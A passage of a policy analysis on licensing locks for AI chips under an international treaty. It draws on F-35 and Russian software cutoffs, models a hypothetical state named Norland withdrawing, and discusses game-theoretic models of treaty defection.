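Sharing the license keys would not prove that an American company had not built in a second off-switch known only to Washington, so China would have the same reasons as in 2025 to doubt the company's assurances. Licensing could make a hidden switch harder to find, because inspectors would expect to see circuits that can stop the chip. The United States would have similar doubts about a license mechanism that Chinese engineers had helped to design.

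Whether the United States would accept such a system is at least as uncertain. Congress has considered tracking chips abroad and blocking their sale, and Foster wants chips to check for a license. None of these measures would let a foreign government withhold permission from a data center in Texas. A treaty between equals would probably have to allow that, and the strong support for tougher controls on China in late 2026 suggests that few lawmakers would welcome it.

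An American licensing law might come first and supply the hardware for a later treaty. Manufacturers would gain experience with license checks, and engineers would find some of the flaws before governments relied on the checks. But if each chip permanently stored a public key and the United States held the matching private key, the treaty's members could not switch the chips to a joint key. The United States could divide its private key among the members, but it could not prove that it had kept no copy.

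## How states have lived with equipment a foreign supplier can cut off

No government has yet had to decide whether to rely on AI chips that need a treaty license, but many rely on other equipment that a foreign supplier could cripple by withdrawing support. Many US allies fly the F-35, an American stealth fighter that depends on parts, software and data from the United States. Most F-35 buyers have worried about a cutoff but have not experienced one. Russia has, because its companies depended on Western business software whose makers began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

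### What an F-35 needs from the United States

Few air forces could keep an F-35 useful for long without American help, as TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* explains, even though the jet can take off without a signed license. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, has kept the rights to key technical data and so largely controls who may do which repairs. Operators have to send many of the sealed electronic units to designated facilities because nobody in their own country knows how to repair them. An air force without new parts could strip some jets to keep others flying, but its fleet would steadily shrink.

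The jets also need fresh data. Before a mission, operators load files on enemy air defenses, which help the F-35 recognize threats and find a route where it is unlikely to be detected. These files depend on work at American facilities and reach the jets through a network called ALIS, which a newer one, ODIN, is replacing. American policy bars 11 customer countries, including Britain and Japan, from running independent tests of their files outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the jets, but the United States gave its final refusal in 2009, according to the analyst Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ.

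TWZ expects a fleet cut off from all this to quickly start becoming unusable. The Swiss defense ministry is more optimistic. Its *Faktenblatt Air2030* (VBS, 2023) says Switzerland could protect its airspace and keep training pilots for at least six months with its borders closed and no parts coming in. Although the ministry was defending its own purchase, its view is compatible with TWZ's, since a fleet can lose much of its value in wartime and still manage peacetime patrols.

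Israel is the only F-35 operator that has negotiated terms freeing it from most of this dependence. It is allowed to fly its jets outside the ALIS network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad. Other customers either lacked the influence to get such terms or did not insist on them.

### The alarm of March 2025

In early March 2025, the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. News outlets in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain then asked whether Washington could also disable its allies' F-35s remotely. According to PC Gamer's *Dutch defense secretary says 'you can jailbreak an F-35'*, a spokesman for the German defense company Hensoldt told the tabloid Bild that a kill switch was "more than just a rumor". He does not seem to have offered any evidence.

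Belgium's defense chief said on March 5 that his country had no indication of a kill switch in the F-35. Two days later, the Swiss ministry said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics. On March 18, the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 program stated, "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears* also found that analysts and officials knew of no evidence for a remote shut-off.

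In the Swiss denial, reproduced in Lockheed Martin's *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*, the ministry acknowledged to voters that the jets depended on foreign support, but insisted that Switzerland needs nobody's consent to use its weapons in its own defense. It said Switzerland could be fully independent of foreign manufacturers only if it developed its weapons entirely at home, which it called unrealistic.

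In February 2026, Dutch State Secretary for Defense Gijs Tuinman suggested that Europe could manage without American permission even for software. He said on a podcast that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone", meaning that operators could change its software without the manufacturer's approval. He gave no details, and Thubron (2026), in *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"*, found little support for the claim. The jet's source code reportedly exceeds eight million lines, and independent researchers cannot buy a jet to look for flaws. Even a successful jailbreak would not provide new mission data or spare parts.

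### Which governments kept buying

Denmark made the most telling decision in October 2025, when it chose to order 16 more F-35s, raising its planned fleet from 27 to 43. This was seven months after the alarm, and Denmark was in a serious dispute with Washington over Greenland. Defence24's *Switzerland will pay more for fewer F-35s. Europe continues buying American fighters* (2026) takes the decision as a sign that even a significant political quarrel need not end a long-term defense relationship. Finland and Poland also kept receiving jets in late 2026, but that is weaker evidence, because withdrawing from an existing order is harder than not placing a new one.

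Switzerland stayed in the program too, and its main dispute with Washington has been about money. It had planned to buy 36 jets at what the government repeatedly called a fixed price, but the contract did not guarantee that price, and Switzerland now expects to get about 30. Parliament still approved another 394 million francs in September 2026, and center-right parties argued that there was no alternative, according to Swissinfo's *Parliament approves CHF3.4 billion for Swiss Armed Forces*. Surveys from spring 2025 found that about 81% of respondents viewed the purchase negatively, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Poll shows majority of Swiss oppose purchase of F-35A Lightning II*, but that figure does not separate worries about American control from other objections.

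Canada has hesitated longest. Prime Minister Mark Carney put its order for 88 F-35 jets under review in March 2025, during a trade war with the United States, and cited the "geopolitical environment". Gizmodo noted that neither he nor Portugal's defense minister, who had voiced similar doubts, mentioned a kill switch. By October 29, 2026, Canada had received its first two jets and committed money for at least 16, but the rest of the order was still under review. Defense Minister David McGuinty said the government was weighing industrial benefits and new autonomous aircraft, according to CityNews' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (2026). Cost is another reason for the hesitation, as the purchase price has risen by almost 46%, to 27.7 billion Canadian dollars.

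The Swedish Gripen E, Canada's main alternative to the F-35, would not free Canada from American control, because the Gripen's engine is subject to US export rules, as El Español's *Canadá recibe sus primeros F-35 de Lockheed Martin* (2026) pointed out. A leaked Canadian air force paper, which the defense ministry confirmed was genuine, planned around the F-35 and did not mention the Gripen, although its text calls it a conceptual framework and not settled policy. Dagens PS's *Läckta dokument* also reported a warning from Yvan Blondin, a retired lieutenant general, that relying only on the F-35 could let a future American administration restrict how Canada used its aircraft.

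Spain declined the F-35. Its defense ministry told Janes in August 2025 that it would rely on the Eurofighter and later on FCAS, a fighter that Spain planned to develop with France and Germany. El País attributed the decision to a plan to spend most of an additional €10.5 billion in defense funding in Europe, according to The Financial Express. FCAS has not been a secure alternative. By June 2026, Airbus, Indra and other companies were offering Spain a substitute, Reuters reported in *Airbus, Indra, others offer Spain alternative to FCAS fighter jet project*.

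Portugal had still not chosen a fighter jet in October 2026. Foreign Minister Paulo Rangel said it was seriously considering the F-35 along with other jets and would decide based on the national interest, Arab News reported in *Portugal seriously considers US F-35 jets along with other options*.

These decisions show that many governments will accept equipment that would slowly degrade without foreign support. They are weaker evidence that the same governments would reject a deliberate kill switch, because nobody offered them a jet that openly had one. However, a series of officials thought it necessary to deny that a switch existed, and none of them argued that the United States was entitled to one or that allies had nothing to fear from it.

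Some governments may have accepted dependence on a foreign supplier only because they had no good alternative. Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher at the British think tank RUSI, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. Most countries that import AI chips have even fewer suppliers to choose from, so they too might reluctantly accept licenses that can lapse.

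Slow degradation also leaves time to bargain. If the Swiss estimate is right, a government that lost American support would have six months to settle the dispute, find parts or change its plans. A chip with a seven-day license would stop within a week of its last renewal. A treaty could allow as much time by issuing six-month licenses, but a departing state with 100,000 accelerators might then have time for two leading training runs. Longer licenses are easier for states to accept but restrain them less.

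### Turkey's expulsion

Turkey is the only F-35 customer that the United States has cut off. In 2019, with support from other partners, Washington expelled Turkey from the program, mainly for buying Russian S-400 air-defense missiles. Turkey could not collect jets and parts it had already paid for, and Turkish companies that had been major suppliers lost their place in production.

Turkey's case is closer to a treaty sanction than the kill-switch rumor is, because a group of partners ended one member's access over its conduct. But the partners withheld new jets, and Turkey had no operational F-35 fleet at home that they could have disabled. The episode therefore resembles the export ban in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement more than a license that lapses.

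Turkey kept the missiles rather than give them up to get the jets back. It continued developing Kaan, its own stealth fighter, which first flew in 2024, and by March 2025 it was also negotiating a return to the F-35 program. A state that lost its chip licenses might likewise negotiate while trying to build replacements.

### What happened when Western software companies left Russia

Western technology companies began suspending business in Russia within days of its invasion of Ukraine. Oracle announced on March 2, 2022, that it had suspended all operations in Russia. SAP, a German company whose software many large firms use to run their accounts and supply chains, said the same day that it would stop sales there. Microsoft suspended new sales on March 4. Cisco, which makes network equipment, halted its Russian business that week and decided in June to close it down.

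The harm to a customer depended on how it had bought its software. Programs installed on a company's own servers under a permanent license generally kept working, but without patches or technical support. SAP said in April 2022 that it intended to end support for such installations in Russia. A customer could still run the program for years, but would find it harder to expand the system, connect it to newer software or fix a security flaw.

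Cloud software is more like a licensed chip, because the supplier runs it on its own computers and can refuse access. Adobe cut off Russia's state-controlled media from its cloud products in March 2022. Other customers kept their services much longer. Microsoft told Russian companies only in March 2024 that it would suspend many of its cloud products, after the European Union had banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software in December 2023.

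In spring 2022 the Russian government responded by legalizing parallel imports, which let traders bring in listed foreign goods without the brand owner's consent. This helped with servers and other equipment, but it could not restore a canceled account or support contract. An Economy Ministry plan from March 2022 also proposed lifting penalties for using unlicensed software from countries that had imposed sanctions. Even without that change, many organizations could keep using copies they already had.

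Moscow ordered the replacement of foreign software in essential services. President Putin's Decree No. 166, of March 30, 2022, covered the most important computer systems in sectors such as health care, energy, transport and banking. State bodies and many state-controlled companies could no longer buy foreign software for these systems without approval, and they had to stop using it there by January 1, 2025. A second decree, in May 2022, set the same deadline for security products from countries that Russia considers unfriendly.

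The first deadline gave operators 33 months. A law signed in April 2025 then extended the duty to use Russian software on such systems to more operators and let the government set a new timetable. Russian suppliers gained customers in the meantime. One of them, Astra Group, which sells a Linux-based operating system, listed its shares in Moscow in October 2023. But legal deadlines and share listings don't show how many hospitals or power companies have switched. Even an official count would be hard to trust, since an organization that still runs forbidden or unlicensed software has good reason not to report it.

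Russia's banks, railways and power grids kept operating after the software companies left. The most likely explanation is that most of the software they needed day to day still ran. If all of it had stopped on a fixed date in March 2022, the government would not have had 33 months to replace it.

### How close the two cases come to a treaty license

Neither the F-35's buyers nor Russia had agreed in advance to lose the use of what they had bought if they left a treaty. The cases also differ from a treaty license in how much of the equipment would still work after a cutoff.

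| | F-35 | Western software in Russia | Chip with a treaty license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut it off | Mainly the US government | Companies, partly under government sanctions | The authorizer |
| What still works afterward | The jet, with aging data and fewer parts | Most installed programs, without support | Nothing, or only limited uses |
| How soon it hurts | Over months, on the Swiss estimate | Within days for some cloud users, over years for many others | When the last license runs out, perhaps within a week |
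| Main ways around it | Stored parts; stripping some jets for others | Copying; parallel imports; Russian software | Unlocking; unlicensed chips; renting abroad |

Each of Russia's ways around the cutoff would work less well for locked chips. Someone who removes the license check from a program can give the altered copy to every company in the country, but a laboratory that opens one chip with Petrie's security blocks has to repeat the work for each additional chip. Chips brought in through a third country would still need license renewals. Russian programmers could start writing a substitute for a foreign program immediately, but a country without advanced chip factories would take many years to build them.

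The comparison is closer for firmware licenses, because a state could copy a single version signed by mistake, as Nvidia's faulty mining driver was, to every chip that accepted it.

### The case for accepting a lapse

The F-35 program shows the drawbacks of one-sided control, which a treaty could reduce. American companies rely on some European suppliers, and European companies rely on American business. BAE Systems, Britain's largest defense company, earned 42% of its 2023 revenue in the United States and 26% in Britain, as the former Royal Air Force officer Greg Bagwell pointed out. But no European government can ground an American fighter squadron by withholding approval. If a treaty required several approvers to renew the licenses for every member's chips, American data centers would depend on foreign consent too. That would be fairer to the approvers, but not to a small importer that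 is not one of them.

A second argument is that the buyer gets better equipment in return. Tuinman said the F-35 would still be better than other fighters even if the updates stopped. An importer might similarly prefer a locked Nvidia chip to a weaker one without a lock. But Tuinman's reasoning depends on the jet still flying after a cutoff. A chip that stops completely is worse than any working alternative, so the argument is much stronger for chips that would keep working for limited uses.

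Governments could also agree to the lapse before buying any chips. They could then pay less for locked chips, keep essential work on other machines, or decline to join the treaty. Russian companies had no comparable chance to prepare, because they didn't know the exact terms on which their suppliers would leave. But consent is useful only if the buyer understands the contract. Switzerland has experienced lawyers and a close relationship with Washington, yet it told its voters for years that it had a fixed price. A treaty would have to state the conditions for refusing a renewal far more clearly than the Swiss contract stated the price.

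### Hospitals, armies and the fear of a crisis

The strongest objection is that a lapse could interrupt services that cannot safely stop. A hospital's ordinary computers would keep working, but the hospital may send its scans to an AI model in a licensed data center, and a power company may use such a model to forecast demand. Russia's deadlines gave such organizations years to change suppliers, whereas under a chip license they would have days or weeks, unless the treaty's notice period was longer.

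A baseline ruleset could keep approved models running after a lapse. Exempting some chips from licensing would be simpler, but even a small exemption could free enough computing power to matter. If a country with 100,000 H100s exempted 2% of them for hospitals and power grids, it could redirect those 2,000 chips to training after leaving the treaty. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, they could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, in about six days. Exempted chips would be much less of a problem for a treaty that restricted only the largest training runs.

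Armed forces would object even more strongly. If a member's army ran its intelligence analysis or air-defense planning on licensed chips, it would need other states' consent to keep using them, and so would fail the test that the Swiss ministry set for its own weapons. Military planners would probably demand exempt chips or refuse to use licensed ones. Either way, the government would have unlicensed chips that inspectors would find very hard to examine, and they would be most valuable to a state about to leave the treaty.

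Governments also have reason to fear that other states would withhold renewals during a crisis unrelated to the treaty. The F-35 alarm began when the United States cut off Ukraine during a war. An even closer parallel may be a more recent episode, in October 2026, when Ukrainian forces reported that terminals for Starshield, a military version of the Starlink satellite network, would no longer work properly above about 160 kilometers an hour, which disrupted their fast drones. Reports disagreed about who had imposed the limit, according to *The F-35's Software Dependencies*, a personal newsletter (Marinero 2026). If the account is accurate, someone outside Ukraine remotely changed what its soldiers' equipment could do.

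Requiring several states to refuse to sign before a chip stops would reduce this danger, since one angry government could not act alone, but some danger would remain because allies often take the same side in a crisis. China has already objected publicly to Nvidia's H20 over an off switch the chip probably did not have. It would have to consider that the United States and its partners might all refuse to sign during a dispute over Taiwan. The United States would have to consider that, in the same dispute, China would hold one of the signing keys for the chips in its data centers.

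## One withdrawal followed through the different designs

How much a refusal to sign would hurt a country depends partly on the lock, and partly on how many unlocked chips the country owns and how fast it can make more. This section compares the same withdrawal under each design, using an invented state called Norland. Its figures do not describe any real country.

Norland owns 1,000,000 licensed accelerators and 200,000 unlicensed ones, each as powerful as an H100. Its factories add 20,000 unlicensed chips a month. The treaty requires three months' notice to withdraw. Each license lasts 30 days, and the other members keep renewing Norland's licenses until its exit takes effect.

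Norland has 1.2 million working chips on the day it gives notice. Its last licenses run out at month four, and the total falls from 1.28 million to 280,000, about 22% of the earlier total. After that, only the factories can replace the lost chips, and Norland gets back to 1.2 million at month 50, nearly four years after the lapse.

Norland's chips can do much less work after the lapse. Between notice and lapse, Norland has almost 5 million chip-months of computing (a chip-month is one chip working for one month). In the whole year after the lapse, it has 4.8 million.

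But 280,000 accelerators is nearly three times the number that a leading developer has used for a single training run. The lapse would leave Norland far behind a rival with millions of chips, but it would not prevent Norland from training an advanced model.

### Changing one assumption at a time

If Norland had stockpiled three spare licenses for each chip, the lapse would come at month seven instead of month four, and 340,000 chips would still work afterward. If the other members instead stopped renewing licenses on the day of the notice, the lapse would come at month one, and 220,000 chips would still work afterward.

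Neither change affects the date of recovery. Norland has to make a million replacement chips, and at 20,000 a month that takes 50 months from the notice, whenever the licenses lapse. Stockpiling only shortens the shortage from 46 months to 43, but those three months could matter a great deal if Norland needed them to finish one important project.

Unlocking chips makes a much bigger difference. If Norland's engineers unlocked 50,000 a month after the lapse, the working stock would grow by 70,000 a month and reach 1.2 million around month 17. If they started unlocking chips on the day of the notice, the stock would reach that size around month 14.

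How hard it would be to unlock 50,000 chips a month depends on the design. If defeating a firmware check took an hour per chip, about 70 workbenches running around the clock would be enough. With 10,000 of Petrie's security blocks on each chip and one minute of work per block, Norland would need about 11,600 machines. The hour and the minute are guesses, but even big errors in them would not eliminate the difference between the designs.

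A single flaw that unlocked every chip would make these calculations irrelevant. If Norland were ready to exploit the flaw by month four, it would lose nothing. If it found the flaw at month ten, it would go from 400,000 working chips to 1.4 million almost at once.

Norland would also keep all its chips running if it could renew their licenses with its signature alone, although flexHEG devices would still be bound by the old rules.

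The table shows these cases for each design. Where a design does not specify the license length or the number of spares, its row includes the assumed value.

| Design and assumption | When the licensed chips stop | Chips working just afterward | Back to 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lock with 30-day licenses, no spares | Month 4 | 280,000 | Month 50 |
| The same, with renewals stopped at notice | Month 1 | 220,000 | Month 50 |
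| Firmware license, three spares per chip | Month 7 | 340,000 | Month 50 |
| Firmware license, one flaw that unlocks all chips by month 4 | Never | 1.28 million at month 4 | Never falls below it |
| Security blocks, allowance capped at seven days | One week after month 3 | About 265,000 | Month 50 |
| Security blocks, 30-day allowance, 50,000 chips unlocked a month after the lapse | Month 4 | 280,000 | Month 17 |
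| flexHEG, three-month rules, enough other states refuse | Month 6 | 320,000 | Month 50 |
| flexHEG, Norland's own signature is enough | Never | 1.28 million at month 4, most under the old rules | Never falls below it |
| Belfield's agreement, with only a ban on new sales | Never | 1.28 million at month 4 | Never falls below it |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues, if Norland cooperates | Removed by month 12 | Almost none | No date, because the chipmaking equipment goes too |
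| The same draft, if Norland refuses | Never, unless others use force | 1.44 million at month 12 | Never falls below it |

The draft by Scher and colleagues has both the best and the worst result for the remaining members. If Norland cooperates, inspectors remove its unlicensed chips too. If Norland turns the inspectors away, it ends the year with more working chips than it had at the start.

A lapse that only slowed the chips would shorten the recovery. Petrie and Aarne describe a minimal version of the flexHEG rules that partly throttles a chip but that nobody can revoke. If it cut Norland's licensed chips to half speed, the state would have the equivalent of 780,000 chips after a lapse at month four and would return to 1.2 million at month 25. If it cut them to a tenth of full speed, the state would have the equivalent of 380,000 and would recover at month 45.

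Norland's recovery depends entirely on its factories. If it could not make its own chips, it would have only its 200,000 unlicensed chips after the lapse. Aarne and Petrie note that countries could spread the chip supply chain so that no state or bloc could make chips alone. That would prolong the effect of a lapse more than any change to the length of the licenses.

### What the example leaves out

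Chips wear out, which matters over 50 months. If every chip lasted four years, Norland's original 200,000 unlicensed chips would be gone by month 48. Factories making 20,000 chips a month could keep at most 960,000 working at a time, so Norland would not get back to 1.2 million. Maintaining that number would take 25,000 new chips a month.

Better chips would speed Norland's recovery. If the power of each new chip rose steadily by 30% a year and none wore out, Norland would regain its original computing power around month 34. But its rivals would be buying better chips too. If the rest of the world doubled its computing power every year, Norland's computing power relative to theirs would be about one-eighteenth of its original level at month 50, even with all 1.2 million chips restored.

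The example also treats all computing as interchangeable. Suppose Norland's hospitals, banks and government offices needed 300,000 chips. Immediately after the lapse, Norland would have none left for AI research unless it took chips away from those services. A government willing to do that would be a more dangerous opponent than one would expect from the totals.

### When does breaking an agreement pay?

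The table shows what Norland could still do after leaving, but not whether leaving or cheating would be worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie give a simple model of that choice for two rival states or blocs. Both start inside an agreement, and one considers violating it secretly. Once the other discovers the violation, it abandons the agreement too and they race. In the model, cheating does not pay if:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

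The terms mean the following:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race, compared with a value of 1 for continued cooperation. At U(W) = 2, a state values winning twice as much as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the state that defects first wins the race.

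Catastrophe and losing both have a value of zero, so the left side is the value the first defector can expect, and the 1 on the right is the value it gives up.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom). The first two terms then multiply to 1.35, and 1 ÷ 1.35 is about 0.74. A state would therefore have to believe that cheating gave it at least a 74% chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie think a state would be very unlikely to have such a high chance if cheating were detected quickly.

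Both inputs, U(W) and P(doom), are guesses. Aarne and Petrie say U(W) would be near 1 for a state that mostly wants to keep what it has, and between 2 and 10 for one that values extra resources in proportion to their amount. They base P(doom) on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. Aarne and Petrie raise this to 10% because an uncontrolled race would be riskier and because the survey question did not cover lesser catastrophes.

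The result is sensitive to the value of winning, U(W). Raising it from 1.5 to 2 lowers the limit from 74% to 56%, so even a modest head start could make cheating worthwhile. A P(doom) of one-third would bring the limit back up to about 75%.

The model probably makes cooperation look somewhat too stable, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than destruction. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would likely prefer defeat. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the limit in their main example would fall from 74% to about 68%.

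### An error in the algebra

Aarne and Petrie also claim that if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W), cooperation is stable no matter how likely the defector is to win. This does not follow from their inequality. If the defector is certain to win, P(W|D) equals 1 and the condition becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which rearranges to P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

| U(W) | Limit on P(doom) as published | Correct limit |
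|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% |

The two formulas agree only when winning is worth exactly twice as much as cooperating. If a state values winning more than that, the published formula makes the agreement look safer than it is. For example, at U(W) = 4 and P(doom) = 30%, cooperation is stable under the published formula, even though a state certain to win could expect a utility of 2.8 from cheating and only 1 from complying.

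The error does not affect the 74% figure, which comes from the original inequality. At Aarne and Petrie's value of 1.5, the correction strengthens their argument, because a lower risk of catastrophe is enough to guarantee stability. They add that no level of risk would really guarantee it, since a state sure of winning could slow down and make its AI development safer.

### Why a lock can help the state that breaks it

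Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement enforced by the chips is less stable than one that only checks how states use them, because a state that secretly breaks the lock competes against rivals whose chips are still locked.

Under an agreement that only verifies behavior, a state that catches another cheating can resume its own forbidden work immediately. The cheater leads by at most the time it took to detect the violation, so its chance of winning stays close to 50%. If the chips enforce the rules, the other states have to change the rules or find their own way around them before resuming their own work. Meanwhile the cheater gets further ahead, and its chance of winning rises.

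Suppose Norland has a rival with the same chips and factories, and each license renewal needs both states' signatures. If Norland finds a flaw that lets it unlock all its chips and then refuses to sign, it has 1.28 million working chips at month four while its rival has 280,000. The two would have been equal without locks, so locks meant to weaken the state that leaves have given Norland more than four times its rival's computing power.

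This objection applies most strongly to rules built into the chip. A plain operating license only switches a chip on or off. If the remaining members could meet the signature threshold without Norland, they could keep renewing one another's licenses and agree to drop the treaty's limits. In that case a plain license is closer to verification, because the members would lose time negotiating but would not have to break their own chips.

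Agreements that rely only on verification also have a weakness. If one collapses, every state can immediately put its large stock of unrestricted chips to forbidden uses, which could start a very fast and dangerous race. Aarne and Petrie note that this danger might discourage defection, since a higher probability of catastrophe, or P(doom), makes cheating less attractive in their model. They would favor enforced rules if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking them, but they do not think that is currently plausible.

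### Does the risk of catastrophe restrain a state?

Other models treat the shared danger differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals already racing to deploy an AI that could do any human cognitive task. A catastrophe would hurt both, whichever of them caused it. When a rival compares deploying now with letting the other go first, the harm from a catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels out, so a greater danger doesn't slow the race in this model.

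The two results differ mainly in what the states expect of each other. Aarne and Petrie assume an agreement that avoids the catastrophe as long as both sides comply, so defection creates the danger. Tan assumes that the rival will probably go ahead anyway and that second place is worth almost nothing. A major power's exit could move the remaining states from the first situation toward the second, where fear of a catastrophe would restrain them less.

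*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that pause frontier AI development. If monitoring catches one secretly advancing, the other can restart, but this threat deters cheating only if the other country would carry it out. In a version where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leading country would rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the cheater. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous.

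Aarne and Petrie avoid this problem by assuming that the other side always responds. A lapse could be a more believable response, although Gan does not consider one. If Norland broke the agreement, the other members could refuse its next renewal and remove most of its computing power without joining a race they feared. This is probably the best argument for a license over an agreement that only verifies compliance, as long as the lock can't be bypassed.

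### What changes when the exit is open

Aarne and Petrie's model covers secret violations, and Gan's covers secret advances during a pause. But a state that leaves openly gets no hidden head start, and if the license lock works, it soon loses the use of most of its chips.

Applying Aarne and Petrie's inequality to an open exit gives a rough idea of the difference. If the lapse cut Norland's chance of winning a race to 20%, leaving would be worth 0.27 with their values for the other terms, compared with 1 for cooperating. Even with an equal chance of winning, leaving would be worth 0.68.

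With these numbers, no state would ever openly leave, which is clearly unrealistic. The model fixes the value of cooperation at 1, but a government usually leaves a treaty because it no longer values it that much. If the value of staying fell to 0.5, Norland would leave once its chance of winning exceeded 37%. A license lapse that held that chance to 20% would still keep Norland in the treaty, but Norland would resent the agreement and have a strong reason to look for a way to break the lock.

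*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes one situation in which a member might reasonably want to leave. A state outside the agreement buys enough chips to rival the leading members and starts building a data center. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice, which would let members withdraw in time to stay ahead. This is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

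Finke assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips. If they could, a member that withdrew would have only a fraction of its computing power once its licenses lapsed, just as an outsider was catching up, which would defeat the purpose of withdrawing. To avoid this, the members would have to agree to keep renewing licenses or all leave together. Continued renewal would require rival governments to agree that the outside threat was real.

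### The temptation to act before the lapse

A state that knows when its chips will stop working has a strong incentive to use them heavily before then. In the four months between notice and lapse, Norland could do as much computing as about 16 training runs that each used 100,000 chips for three months. With plain operating licenses, nothing in the chips would stop it from using all of that computing for work the treaty forbids. This would break the treaty during the first three months, but a government about to leave the treaty might not care.

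Gan's figures suggest that four months could be enough for Norland to reach the frontier where the leader stopped. Each country's stock of chips keeps growing during a pause, so a country that resumes development later needs less time to catch up. Gan's example includes a country six months behind the leader with the same computing power. At the start of the pause it would need 4.4 months to catch up, slightly longer than Norland has before its licenses lapse. A year later it would need only 2.4 months, well within Norland's limit. The model is illustrative and not a forecast, but the trend is plausible. Licenses and notice periods would have to get shorter as the pause went on.

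FlexHEG rules would make the rush much less of a problem, because the chips would keep blocking forbidden training until the rules expired. Rules that bind the chips throughout the notice period, followed by a lapse, would therefore restrain a departing state better than a plain license. But they bring back the danger that one state breaks the lock while the others remain bound.

Stopping renewals at notice would cut Norland's computing before the lapse by about three-quarters, but it would also penalize giving notice so heavily that a government would hide its intentions for as long as it could. A gradual reduction might be a reasonable compromise. If the members renewed three-quarters of Norland's licenses after the first month, half after the second and a quarter after the third, its licensed chips would do 2.5 million chip-months of work instead of 4 million.

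That would also give Norland time to change its mind. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and reversed the decision before the notice period ended, as Finke recounts, though it withdrew again in 2003. If Norland reversed its decision at month two, the members could restore every license within days.

If the other members expected Norland to rush before its licenses lapsed, they might stop its renewals early, impose sanctions or sabotage its data centers. Norland would expect this and hurry even more. Tan reaches a similar but less specific conclusion, that verification can slow a race during development but makes the final stage, when one side may break out, less stable. Tan suggests that an agreement to share the winner's gains could reduce the danger, since the side that came second would then lose less.

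The most serious effect of a strong lock may be that it encourages a state to look for a way around the lock before announcing its withdrawal. In the example above, an open exit with a 20% chance of winning was worth 0.27 to Norland. If Norland could first break the lock in secret and raise its chance to 80%, defecting would be worth 1.08, just enough to make it worthwhile. A government that wanted to leave would therefore have good reason to keep complying in public while its engineers looked for a flaw, and to give notice only after they had found one. The states that left openly might then be mostly those whose chips would keep running after their licenses lapsed.
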